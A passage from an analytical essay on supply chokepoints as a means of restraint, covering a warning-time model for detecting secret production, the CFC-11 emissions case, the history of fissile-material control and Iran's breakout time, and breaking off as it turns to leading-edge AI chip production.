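German tank makers could replace bearings from Schweinfurt with bearings from stock, Sweden or other German plants, or with plain bearings. Methamphetamine precursors were also replaceable, because producers could use other chemicals and dealers could buy imported methamphetamine. German fuel was much closer to irreplaceable by the end of 1944. Germany had lost Romania's oil, its synthetic fuel plants were crippled and its stocks were nearly gone, so the plan for the Ardennes offensive that December relied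 on capturing Allied fuel.

A route that avoids the input is tolerable if it depends on something else the holders control, such as the second cocaine chemical after 2006. If the route is open, the chokepoint can delay the act only until somebody makes that route work. The quickest open route determines how long the delay can last, even if it is expensive and produces a poor result, provided the result is good enough for the act.

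The list can include only known routes, and people who want to get around a control will look for new ones. Chemists have already created precursors solely to avoid drug regulations. A list based on physical necessity is less vulnerable to new routes than one based on cost, because a new route would then require a discovery about nature rather than just a cleverer product.

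## Visible and slow bypass: the warning-time test

A target that can neither buy an input nor replace it may try to produce it in secret. The holders can stop this only if they find out early enough to act, which they won't if the target can finish in a month or hide the plant throughout a ten-year build. We therefore have to judge visibility and build time together.

The build time runs from the decision to bypass the control until the target has enough of the input. The detection time runs from the same decision until the holders discover the project, and the response time from that discovery until they have stopped it. The holders succeed if

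detection time + response time < build time.

The warning time is the build time left after detection, so the condition also means that the warning time must exceed the response time. In the town that banned fireworks, suppose a household needs three weeks to mix its own powder. If a neighbour smells sulphur after one week, the town has two weeks of warning, and the constable can stop the display if he needs one week to get a warrant. But if the household can fetch rockets from the cousin in an afternoon, the warrant will come too late even if the neighbour notices immediately.

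### A simple model

Suppose the holders have the same chance *p* of discovering a secret project in every month that it runs. The chance that they miss it for *m* months in a row is (1 − *p*)^*m*, so the chance that they discover it within *m* months is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*.

If the project takes *B* months and the response takes *R* months, discovery is early enough only if it happens in the first *B* − *R* months, so *m* = *B* − *R*.

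Suppose the holders have a 5 percent chance each month of discovering a build and need six months to respond. A 24-month build gives them 18 months in which to discover it, and they stop it about 60 percent of the time. A ten-year build gives them 114 months, and they stop it more than 99 percent of the time. They never stop a six-month build, because the response alone takes that long.

| Build time | Stopped in time, *p* = 1% | Stopped in time, *p* = 5% | Stopped in time, *p* = 10% |
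|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 year | 6% | 26% | 47% |
| 2 years | 17% | 60% | 85% |
| 5 years | 42% | 94% | 99.7% |
| 10 years | 68% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |

A long build time can make up for poor monitoring. To have a 90 percent chance of stopping a two-year build, the holders need about a 12 percent chance of detecting it each month. For a ten-year build, 2 percent is enough. Against very short builds, only a faster response helps. If the holders cut their response time to three months, they stop 14 percent of six-month builds.

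For restraint to last decades, the holders will probably have to stop more than one attempt at bypass. If five targets try two-year builds and the outcomes are independent, the holders have an 8 percent chance of stopping all five. With ten-year builds, the chance is about 99 percent.

Some targets will not try to bypass a chokepoint if they expect to fail. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, counts on the risk of early detection to deter states from diverting nuclear material, though it calls the level of deterrence essentially non-quantifiable. A 60 percent chance of failure might deter a government that has a lot to lose from exposure, but it would be less discouraging to one that thinks its survival depends on the project, especially if the worst penalty is the loss of a plant.

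### Where the model is too optimistic

The figure of more than 99 percent for ten-year builds depends on the chance of discovery each month being independent of earlier months. But a project that is well hidden in its first year is likely to be well hidden in its ninth. Suppose half of all projects have a 10 percent chance of discovery each month and the other half are invisible. The average monthly chance is still 5 percent at the start, but the holders would stop only about half of ten-year builds, and a longer build time would hardly help them.

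Projects are also harder to see early on, when they consist of a few engineers making drawings. If a two-year project is invisible for its first year, the holders have six useful months instead of 18, and their chance of stopping it drops from 60 to 26 percent.

The chance of detection also depends on the sufficient quantity, because a target that needs less of the input can use a smaller site. *How to Catch a GPU* divides the enforcement of an AI agreement into watching registered chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones, and concludes that finding hidden chips becomes intractable first as the number needed for a violation falls. A site with the computing capacity of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts, and between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide are larger than that. A site with the capacity of 100 such chips draws only a tenth of a megawatt. Between 10,000 and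 30,000 data centres are at least that large, and millions of ordinary commercial buildings use a similar amount of power.

More candidates mean more false alarms. Suppose one illegal site is hidden among 30,000 legal ones, and a screening method wrongly flags 1 percent of the legal sites. Inspectors would have 300 false leads, which would take 30 weeks to check at ten visits a week. With 1,000 candidates, they would have ten false leads and could finish in a week. The holders could demand stronger evidence before sending anyone, but then they would miss more real violations. The IAEA's technical advisers recognised this problem in the 1970s. They made the probability of a false alarm one of four numbers to set for nuclear inspections, along with the significant quantity, the detection time and the detection probability (Cochran 2005, *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*).

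More efficient chips make sites harder to find, even if the amount of computing needed stays the same. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts and notes that chip performance per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, the same amount of computing would need about 12 megawatts after five years and just over 1 megawatt after ten.

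Stocks can reduce the build time to almost nothing. The IAEA estimates how long a state would need to turn various nuclear materials into the metal parts of a bomb, assuming it has already built and tested everything else.

| Starting material | Time to finished metal parts |
|---|---|
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months |
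| Compounds of plutonium or highly enriched uranium | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days |

Cochran finds the shortest estimate reasonable, because Los Alamos seems to have made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. When he wrote, the IAEA's goal was to detect the diversion of such material within a month, by which time a state could have finished the parts. He thought even a month was far too short for diplomatic pressure to work, or for the agency's staff to report to its governing board and the board to report to the UN Security Council. Inspectors who detect a theft from such a stock on the day it happens may still be too late, so a chokepoint's holders have to deal with large stocks before they rely on it.

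Finally, the holders may discover a project and do nothing. *How to Catch a GPU* ends its analysis at detection and leaves open what response should follow. Governments may hesitate, for example, because the evidence comes from a spy they want to protect, because the target is an ally or a major customer, or because stopping the project would require an act of war. If the holders act on only half of their discoveries, their chance of stopping a ten-year build falls from over 99 percent to about 50 percent, and a longer build time cannot make up the difference.

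### The secret production of CFC-11

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are industrial gases that destroy the ozone layer. Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, countries agreed to end CFC production by 2010, and reported production of one of them, CFC-11, had been close to zero since 2006. Nobody controlled an input that a secret producer would have needed, so there was no chokepoint, but the case is an unusually well-documented test of whether outsiders can notice a hidden industry.

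The evidence came from air samples that the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) collects at remote sites. Without new production, the only large source of CFC-11 should have been old insulating foam. Foam leaks less as it empties, so scientists expected the concentration in the air to fall faster and faster. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that the concentration fell at a constant rate from 2002 to 2012 and about half as fast after that.

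The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres also grew by 50 percent, which is what new emissions in the north would cause. This was evidence against another possible explanation for the slower fall, that changes in the upper atmosphere were removing less of the gas. After 2012, but not before, autumn samples with more CFC-11 at the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii also contained more of other industrial gases, including some that eastern Asia emits in large quantities.

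Montzka and colleagues estimated that CFC-11 emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000, from 54,000 in 2002–2012 to 67,000 in 2014–2016. More detailed simulations suggested that changes in the atmosphere might account for as much as half of the increase, but no simulation with constant emissions reproduced the growing difference between the hemispheres. Old foam was an unlikely source, because its leak rate would have had to double in 15 years. The team concluded that somebody was making CFC-11 without reporting it.

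Remote stations can show that emissions have risen, but they are too far away to locate the source region precisely. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) used measurements from closer stations, at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*, in Dialogue Earth, explains that the researchers combined these measurements with weather data to simulate how plumes of pollution travel. They traced the emissions mainly to Shandong, Hebei and the surrounding provinces, and estimated the increase from eastern China at about 7,000 tonnes a year.

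This was about 60 percent of the global rise, give or take 40 percentage points, according to *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021). Emissions of carbon tetrachloride, a raw material for CFC-11, had also risen in eastern China. The air measurements could not identify the industry responsible, but foam manufacturing was a likely source. The University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* mentions earlier reports by the Environmental Investigation Agency and the *New York Times* that Chinese foam manufacturers were using CFC-11, and adds that the Chinese authorities had closed some illegal plants.

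In 2019 global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes, to roughly their level before the rise. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* (2021) reports that eastern China's emissions were down to about 5,000 tonnes that year. The timing suggests that exposure worked, but exposure may not be the whole explanation. Chipperfield and colleagues note that eastern China's emissions of carbon tetrachloride had started to fall around 2017, and those of a related gas, CFC-12, around 2016, both before the discovery became public.

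The monitoring failed the warning-time condition. The rise began in 2013 and became public in 2018, about five years after the producers started. If detection took five years on average, the monthly chance of detection would be about 1.7 percent, and holders who need six months to respond would stop only 26 percent of two-year builds.

The failure did little harm because emissions stayed high for only a few years. Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that the unexpected emissions totalled 120,000 to 440,000 tonnes by 2019 and will delay the recovery of the ozone layer by 0.4 to 1.3 years globally. Continued high emissions could have significantly delayed the recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole. Late detection is tolerable when damage builds up slowly and stops growing soon after the activity ends, but detection this late would have been useless against a project that needed five years to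 build one weapon.

CFC-11 was also easier to detect than most inputs would be. The gas spreads around the world and stays in the air for decades, so a sampling station in Hawaii can detect emissions from a factory in China. An idle stock of chips or plutonium leaves no such trace. Air sampling can't detect CFC-11 either while it remains inside foam, and Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that new foam in eastern China may hold up to 112,000 tonnes of it.

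Monitoring also has to continue after the scandal is over. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) could not determine whether all the unexpected emissions had stopped, partly because of gaps in the network of stations. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports the World Meteorological Organization's warning that the ability to track the long-term recovery is disappearing. A long restraint would require governments to keep paying for instruments for generations, which they may find hard when the instruments mostly confirm good news.

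Monitors may also have to look beyond secret producers. The Montreal Protocol lets factories use ozone-depleting substances as raw materials for other chemicals, on the assumption that very little escapes. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery* describes a study that projects losses of 3.6 percent of the amount produced, compared with an earlier estimate of 0.5 percent. These legal emissions could delay the ozone layer's recovery at middle latitudes by 6 to 11 years, much longer than the estimated global delay from the illegal CFC-11.

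### Why build times shrink

A build time that seems safe when the holders impose a control may be much shorter twenty years later. The first producer of a difficult input spends years finding out what works, while later ones know that success is possible and can read its patents, hire its engineers and avoid its mistakes. Cochran cites an Oak Ridge National Laboratory study that concluded a state could have a small plant extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel four to six months after construction began. Holders who need six months to respond could not stop such a plant from starting up, even if they discovered it on the first day of construction.

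Denial can shorten the build time, since it gives the target a reason to invest in its own supply, as Chinese chip companies did in response to American controls. Much of this investment is visible, but that does not help the holders if they have no right to stop it. A country can openly train engineers and build an industry for permitted products, and decide only later to use them for the restrained activity. The secret part of the project might then take one year instead of ten.

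Build time also falls when the sufficient quantity falls. Suppose a project needs 2,400 units of an input and can produce 100 a month, so it takes two years. In the illustration, the holders stop it 60 percent of the time. If a better design needs only 1,200 units, the project takes one year and the holders' chance of stopping it falls to 26 percent. If the site is also smaller and the monthly chance of detection falls to 2 percent, they stop it only 11 percent of the time.

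*How to Catch a GPU* predicts something like this in AI, as better algorithms and chips let developers do the same work in smaller buildings, and new training methods let them spread it over distant sites with slow connections. The paper suggests studying whether restrictions such as research bans could slow these trends. Such bans might give governments more time, but governments would have to police what scientists do, and chokepoints are appealing largely because they avoid that kind of intrusion.

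AI might also shorten the build time for inputs that have nothing to do with computing. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI able to speed up research could produce a century's worth of technological progress in a few years. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, extends the argument to factories, suggesting that once AI can do all the mental work, robots and the factories that make them could double in number about once a year, even with current physical technology. Both are forecasts about systems much more capable than those of 2025, and experiments and construction may be harder to speed up than thinking.

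How much this matters for a chokepoint depends on how long each stage of the bypass takes. Suppose a ten-year build consists of six years of research and four of construction. If AI makes the research ten times faster and leaves construction unchanged, the project takes 4.6 years. Holders who have a 5 percent chance of detecting it each month and need six months to respond still have a 92 percent chance of stopping it. If construction also becomes twice as fast, the project takes 2.6 years and their chance falls to 72 percent.

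The holders could use AI too, for instance to search satellite images or shipping records. If detection and response sped up by the same factor as building, the holders' chances would stay about the same. Detection might well keep up, but response is less likely to, because governments spend much of the response time agreeing on what to do.

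## Fissile material

In 1944, a year before the first nuclear explosion, the American and British governments began trying to corner the supply of uranium, the raw material of nuclear weapons.

Natural uranium can't sustain the explosive chain reaction a nuclear weapon needs, because only about 0.7 percent of it is uranium-235, the isotope that splits easily enough. A weapon maker needs either highly enriched uranium, which has a much larger share of uranium-235, or plutonium, which barely exists in nature but which reactors make from uranium-238. The IAEA classifies uranium as highly enriched at 20 percent uranium-235 or more, though weapons-grade uranium is around 90 percent. The agency also monitors uranium-233, a third possible material, which reactors make from thorium. Even a hydrogen bomb, which gets much of its energy from fusing light atoms, needs a fission explosion to set it off.

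*The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) calls the production of fissile material the most difficult step in building a nuclear weapon. Uranium-235 and the far more common uranium-238 behave almost identically in chemical reactions and differ in weight by only about 1 percent, so an enrichment plant has to repeat a tiny separation many times. Plutonium is easier to extract because it is a different element from uranium, but the fuel that contains it leaves the reactor so radioactive that workers must do the extraction, called reprocessing, by remote control behind heavy shielding.

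### No substitutes

*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, is a study by a board of consultants for the US State Department on whether atomic energy could be controlled. The board found that uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium can't start one alone, so anyone who wants to use it first needs a fairly substantial amount of uranium. The board noted that control would be vastly harder if people could get atomic energy from clay or iron.

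The board hoped that a control system limited to uranium and thorium would stay valid for a decade or two. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb only six years later, sooner than the board's members had expected. But that bomb needed a fission bomb to ignite it, and eighty years on nobody is known to have built a nuclear weapon without using uranium at some stage. No other input in this comparison meets the second criterion so well, because physics rules out the alternatives.

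A target can still choose between the plutonium and uranium routes. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, before it could make any plutonium, and Iraq then put its effort into secret uranium enrichment. North Korea started with plutonium and added enrichment later. Holders who close one route therefore have to watch the other more closely.

### The attempt to corner uranium

The Nuclear Museum's *Combined Development Trust* (2014) describes how General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, tried to secure uranium for the American bomb and keep it from everyone else, above all the Soviet Union. A secret intelligence programme read tens of thousands of documents and sent geologists abroad to locate the world's ore, compiling information on more than fifty countries. In 1944 the United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust to buy the rights to it. To avoid questions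 from Congress, the Manhattan Project moved tens of millions of dollars into Groves's personal bank account.

The most valuable source was the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo. Its best ore was about 65 percent uranium oxide, at a time when 0.03 percent was good for most mines. The Belgian government granted the Trust exclusive rights to the mine's output in 1945, and Brazil and the Netherlands agreed to keep their own supplies from the Soviet Union.

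That December, Groves (1945), in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, reported how much the Trust's countries controlled.

| Uranium | Share of the Trust's countries | Where the rest was |
|---|---|---|
| Output of countries already producing | 97% | Not stated |
| Large lower-grade deposits ready for early development | 60% | Sweden |
| Large low-grade deposits usable in ten years or more, at any cost | 35% | Soviet Union and Argentina |

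The famous 97 percent figure measures what mines were producing, not what was in the ground. A miner has to dig about 1.5 tonnes of the best Congolese ore to get a tonne of oxide, but more than 3,300 tonnes if the ore is 0.03 percent oxide. No business would do this while Shinkolobwe was selling, so the poor deposits did not appear in the production figures. Groves did not expect the Soviet Union to get at its own ore unless it completely disregarded the cost. He was wrong to assume that Stalin's government, which thought it needed the bomb, would weigh the cost as a mining company would.

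The amount needed to start an atomic project was also small compared with the supply. Groves treated 100 tons of uranium and thorium as the minimum. By the end of 1946 the Manhattan Project had acquired about 9,100 tonnes of uranium oxide. Even under a monopoly, a leak of 3 percent of that amount, some 270 tonnes, could have let a rival begin.

Stalin knew some of what the Trust was doing, because Donald Maclean, a senior diplomat at the British embassy in Washington, was a Soviet spy. Soviet geologists searched the whole country, but the promising deposits in Central Asia were so remote that mines there would take years to build. Most of the early ore came from East Germany and Czechoslovakia. According to the Nuclear Museum, the Soviet Union was mining enough uranium by 1948 for industrial-scale enrichment, and it tested a bomb in 1949. The shortage of ore clearly made the Soviet project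 harder and certainly did not delay it by decades, but nobody can say how many months it added.

The Trust also failed on visibility. Groves had excellent information about deposits in countries his geologists could visit, but neither he nor anyone else in the West had a good idea of how much ore the Soviet Union was extracting. In 1948 he was still telling magazine readers that the Soviet Union lacked the precision industry and the scientists to match the American project.

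Groves told his superiors in 1945 that there was "no possibility" of complete control over the world's uranium and thorium. He also asked them to keep the information from American citizens, some of whom might be tempted to profit from it.

### From mines to plants

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* warned that if every nation could mine its own uranium subject to inspection, inspectors would have great difficulty working out what each mine was for, since the same ore can feed a power station or a bomb. The report proposed that an international authority own or lease all useful deposits and carry out the dangerous steps itself, so that anyone else caught doing them would be in plain violation. This would have been a form of world government for one industry. The United States took a modified version to the United Nations in June 1946, and the Soviet Union rejected it.

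Governments then settled for controlling a later stage of production. Uranium ore is fairly common, but enrichment and reprocessing plants need specialised equipment and skilled people, and for a long time only a few countries had either. This made the plants a better chokepoint than ore, and American officials were already guarding this stage in the early 1950s. Documents published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, describe how Brazilian chemists went secretly to occupied West Germany to learn about gas centrifuges, then a crude and experimental way to enrich uranium. The occupation authorities refused to let Brazil buy any, although the machines would have needed many years to produce enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon.

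The 1970 Non-Proliferation Treaty gave this control a legal basis. Members without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted IAEA inspection of their nuclear material. In return, they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology. The treaty does not forbid them to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel, so a member can openly build most of what it needs for a bomb.

In 1974 India, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, set off a nuclear explosion using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The explosion showed that suppliers' checks were too weak, and the main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group agrees on lists of equipment and materials that members will export only under conditions such as IAEA inspection. After the 1991 Gulf War revealed how much ordinary industrial equipment Iraq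 had bought for its weapons programme, the group added a list of goods with both nuclear and civilian uses. The group has no enforcement powers of its own, so its rules bind members only as far as their own governments enforce them.

### What inspectors look for

Inspectors checking for diversion of material from civilian sites need to know how much matters and how quickly they must notice its loss. The IAEA defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. It also set a timeliness goal for each kind of material, which is the longest that a sudden diversion should go undetected.

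| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Fresh highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | The same amounts | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 1 year |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 1 year |

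The goals can be longer in countries where the agency has concluded that there are no undeclared nuclear activities.

No comparable table exists for chips or rockets. Physics sets a fairly stable minimum for the amount of material a bomb needs, so inspectors can count material against that threshold for decades without revising it every year.

Counting works well for sealed fuel rods, but less well where material flows through a plant as liquid or powder. Suppose a reprocessing plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and its operators can measure the flow to within 1 percent. The uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. That error could make an honest operator appear to have lost enough plutonium for ten bombs, or let a dishonest one hide a theft. Inspectors therefore also use cameras and seals, and take measurements more often than once a year. They also plan for deliberate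 deception, and the IAEA's list of methods includes falsified records, dummy fuel assemblies, and material borrowed from another site during an inspection.

None of this helps if the target never declares the plant. In 1993, after the discoveries in Iraq, the agency began a programme to look for undeclared activities as well as check declared ones. This led to the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors more information and wider access in the countries that accept it. Whether inspectors can find a secret plant depends heavily on how big it has to be.

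### How the centrifuge changed the problem

The first enrichment plants were so large that they were hard to conceal. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* quotes the nuclear scientist R. Scott Kemp on the gaseous-diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which pushed uranium gas through porous barriers. The plant employed some 12,000 people at its wartime peak, enclosed 44 acres under a single roof, and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as the city of Detroit. Plutonium production is also hard to conceal because reactors give off a lot of heat and reprocessing releases radioactive gases.

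A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it, so that the heavier atoms drift outwards. By the 1960s, according to Kemp, a few engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that enriched enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a high-school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator. It might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

American officials were already worried about small, secret centrifuge plants more than fifty years before the documents recording their concern came out. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) includes a declassified report in which Union Carbide Nuclear Company, a government contractor, judged that such a plant would "not be too difficult" to build.

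Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly all states could now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or any materials that export controls could stop. In an interview for MIT News' *3 Questions*, he explained that the necessary tools were state of the art in the 1950s, when the United States designed its policy, but that industry has long since moved past them. Kemp also studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. He found that more than a dozen countries had developed the technology independently, and that existing policies would not have stopped them. Because small plants are also very hard to detect, he concludes that governments should work mainly on the reasons states want nuclear weapons.

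If Kemp is right, fissile material is now much weaker on three of the four criteria, and only the lack of substitutes is intact. Almost any state could become a producer, its plant would be hard to detect, and the build time would be short. Kemp estimates that countries working alone on simple centrifuges took an average of two years to develop one. Building and running the plant would take longer, but if small plants are as hard to detect as he thinks, the holders would still discover many of them too late.

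Kemp sees some use in controls. He thinks Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed because of their own politics and bureaucracy, but that technical barriers can make such weaknesses worse. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, welcomed the article as a case for shifting the balance of policy towards states' motives and calculations and away from over-dependence on restricting supply. He noted that the question had divided American nuclear experts since 1945.

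The political scientist Alexander Montgomery is more doubtful that the technology spreads easily. In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, he examines A. Q. Khan's smuggling network, which should have been the easiest case for proliferation. Khan took centrifuge plans from Urenco, a European enrichment company, for Pakistan's programme. His network later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea.

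Montgomery argues that Khan's help slowed his customers down. Urenco had already abandoned the design, and the plans were incomplete and inaccurate. They also left out the designers' tacit knowledge, the practical understanding that people acquire by doing the work and can't easily write down. Pakistan dropped a simpler centrifuge in favour of Khan's, which took six years to complete. Iran recognised that its first model was poor but could not test one based on a new design until 2009. Because all the customers used the same parts, intelligence agencies knew what to look for. They followed a shipment of parts from the factory and intercepted it on its way to Libya in 2003. What they learned about the machines later helped sabotage Iran's enrichment.

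The contrast between six years and two does not show that help causes delay, because states that seek help are often the ones least able to do the work, as Montgomery points out. Pakistan might have been slow anyway. His cases are also mostly buyers, whereas Kemp worries mainly about a state that buys nothing. The two accounts are fairly compatible. Export controls and intelligence are most effective against weak programmes that buy abroad, and much less effective against a competent state that makes its own parts.

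North Korea became such a state. It ordered aluminium tubes whose dimensions pointed to centrifuges, and Montgomery thinks governments could have handled that warning better. But it quickly moved to making centrifuge parts at home, probably by 2009. Its first bomb, tested in 2006, used plutonium and so did not depend on centrifuges. IAEA inspectors had found inconsistencies in the country's plutonium declarations as early as 1992. A deal with the United States froze its reactor from 1994 to 2002, after which North Korea expelled the inspectors and left the treaty. Other governments thus had 14 years of warning before the test and used some of it well, but they never found a way to stop the programme for good.

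Many observers were also watching Pakistan. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 because of the country's enrichment plant, then resumed it two years later, when Pakistan had become a valuable partner against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

### Breakout time and Iran

Breakout time is how long a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, using the plants and stocks it already has. It is only the last part of the build time for the material, because it leaves out the years spent building the plants. It also leaves out the work of turning the uranium into a weapon. As a rough rule,

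breakout time = enrichment work still to do ÷ work the plants can do each month.

Suppose a bomb's worth of material takes 100 units of work starting from natural uranium, and a state's plants do 10 units a month. The breakout time is ten months. If the state already holds enough partly enriched uranium to save it 90 of those units, the breakout time is one month.

Starting with partly enriched uranium saves so much work because most of the effort in enrichment comes early. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. If a plant keeps all 7, it has to remove about 844 of the others to reach 4.5 percent, a level typical of power-station fuel. It then has to remove only about 144 more to reach 60 percent, and another 4 to reach 90 percent.

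Before the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers, the Obama administration put Iran's breakout time at two to three months. The deal reduced Iran's capacity, from about 19,000 installed centrifuges to about 6,000, and its head start, from about 10 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to 300 kilograms, enriched to no more than 3.67 percent. The administration estimated that breakout would then take at least a year, which would leave time to detect it and agree on a response. The main limits were to last only 10 to 15 years, but the United States left the deal in 2018 and Iran began to exceed them the next year. In July 2024 the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, put the breakout time at one or two weeks, shorter than the IAEA's one-month goal for detecting a diversion.

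In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites for 12 days. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants that inspectors knew about, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). They also ended most of the inspectors' verification work. On 12 June Iran had declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that day, and as of November 2026 they had still not seen it. The IAEA does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

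The agency also can't account for Iran's most sensitive stock, which on 13 June 2025 was 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency can't establish how much there is now, in what form, or where. At 60 percent, the stock would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. This is consistent with a warning by the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, that the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs. Inspectors should check such material every month, but by mid-November they had not done so for 17 months. They can still account for the Russian-supplied fuel at the Bushehr power station, which they inspected in September, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

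Any breakout estimate made now is largely guesswork, because inspectors don't know the size of the stock or the number of working centrifuges. In August the Israeli news site ynet, in *חמשת חודשי המלחמה לא עצרו את הגרעין האיראני* (2026), cited experts who thought Iran could make a bomb in less than a year. It also reported an American intelligence assessment that the large stock at Isfahan was still within reach. The experts' estimate covers making a whole bomb, so it isn't comparable with Blinken's one or two weeks.

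The bombing destroyed Iran's main plants, so it probably lengthened the time Iran would need to produce large amounts of new material. But it also made a secret effort with the existing stock much harder to detect. The chokepoint's holders can no longer check whether Iran can recover that stock or whether it has a hidden plant to enrich it further, and whether the bombing left them better off depends on both.

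Iran says that it can't discuss inspections while the American president threatens further attacks. The United States and Israel struck the country again in February 2026. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at an IAEA meeting on 19 November. Iran has also told the agency that it fears its information will leak, after the United States offered up to $20 million for details of the nuclear programme. Iran may be using this fear as an excuse, but the risk is real, because the same information that lets inspectors verify a stock would let an air force find it. States that hold a chokepoint and may also bomb the target therefore give it a reason to keep inspectors out.

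### Why only nine states have nuclear weapons

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy said that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. More than sixty years later, nine states have them. South Africa built a few weapons and dismantled them, and three former Soviet republics gave up the ones they had inherited. Montgomery notes that a growing number of states could build nuclear weapons but do not have them.

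That gap is the best evidence that control of materials can't be the whole explanation. Japan, West Germany, Sweden, Switzerland and Australia all explored nuclear weapons but went no further, which Montgomery attributes largely to a lack of clear motive. Brazil and Argentina went somewhat further before stopping. Several of these countries had the industry to make fissile material, so a shortage was not what stopped them.

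Kemp's explanation is that most states gain more from good relations with the United States and other opponents of proliferation than they would from a bomb, especially if nobody is threatening them. He also gives some credit to norms, since nearly every country has formally promised to forgo or abolish nuclear weapons. A chokepoint would most need to hold back the states from which he expects trouble: those with few such ties, like North Korea, those with powerful enemies, like Iran, and any that fear for their existence.

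Poor management has stopped others. Montgomery cites research finding that personalist dictatorships, in which one leader dominates the state, seek nuclear weapons more often than other governments but succeed less often. Equipment controls probably help stop these programmes, because a badly run programme has more difficulty working around a missing part.

These causes are hard to separate because governments have often used them together. In the mid-1970s South Korea wanted to buy a reprocessing plant from France. The United States, which had troops in South Korea and guaranteed its security, pressed it to cancel the purchase, and South Korea did so in 1976. This could count as a success for material control, because South Korea never got the plant, or for the alliance, because it gave the American pressure its force. Material control can also weaken the motive for building a bomb, since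 a government that believes its neighbour is years away from one has less reason to start its own programme. None of these accounts quantifies how much each cause contributed, and there are too few historical cases to estimate it.

The case for controlling fissile material is much stronger for terrorists than for states. A group that wants to destroy a city has no alliance to lose and may not care about norms, so the usual reasons for state restraint don't apply. It is also very unlikely to be able to run an enrichment plant or a reactor without a government's protection. Its realistic options are to steal fissile material or get it from a state, so guarding existing stocks is more important than searching for new plants.

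## Leading-edge chips: who can make them and how long copying takes

The gas centrifuge weakened control of fissile material because it let a small team do the work of an enormous plant. Nobody has found a similar shortcut for the most advanced computer chips. Only one company sells the machine that prints their finest circuits, and the industry took more than two decades to bring that technology from research into mass production.

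### From design to finished chip

Engineers lay out an AI chip's circuits with specialised design software and send the design to a factory called a fab. The fab builds up the circuits in layers on a thin silicon disc called a wafer. A lithography machine projects each layer's pattern onto the wafer with light, and the finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. A packaging plant then mounts the chip beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which can feed it data fast enough to keep it busy.

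Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, brings together market shares for each stage, mostly for 2025.

| Stage | Suppliers | Share |
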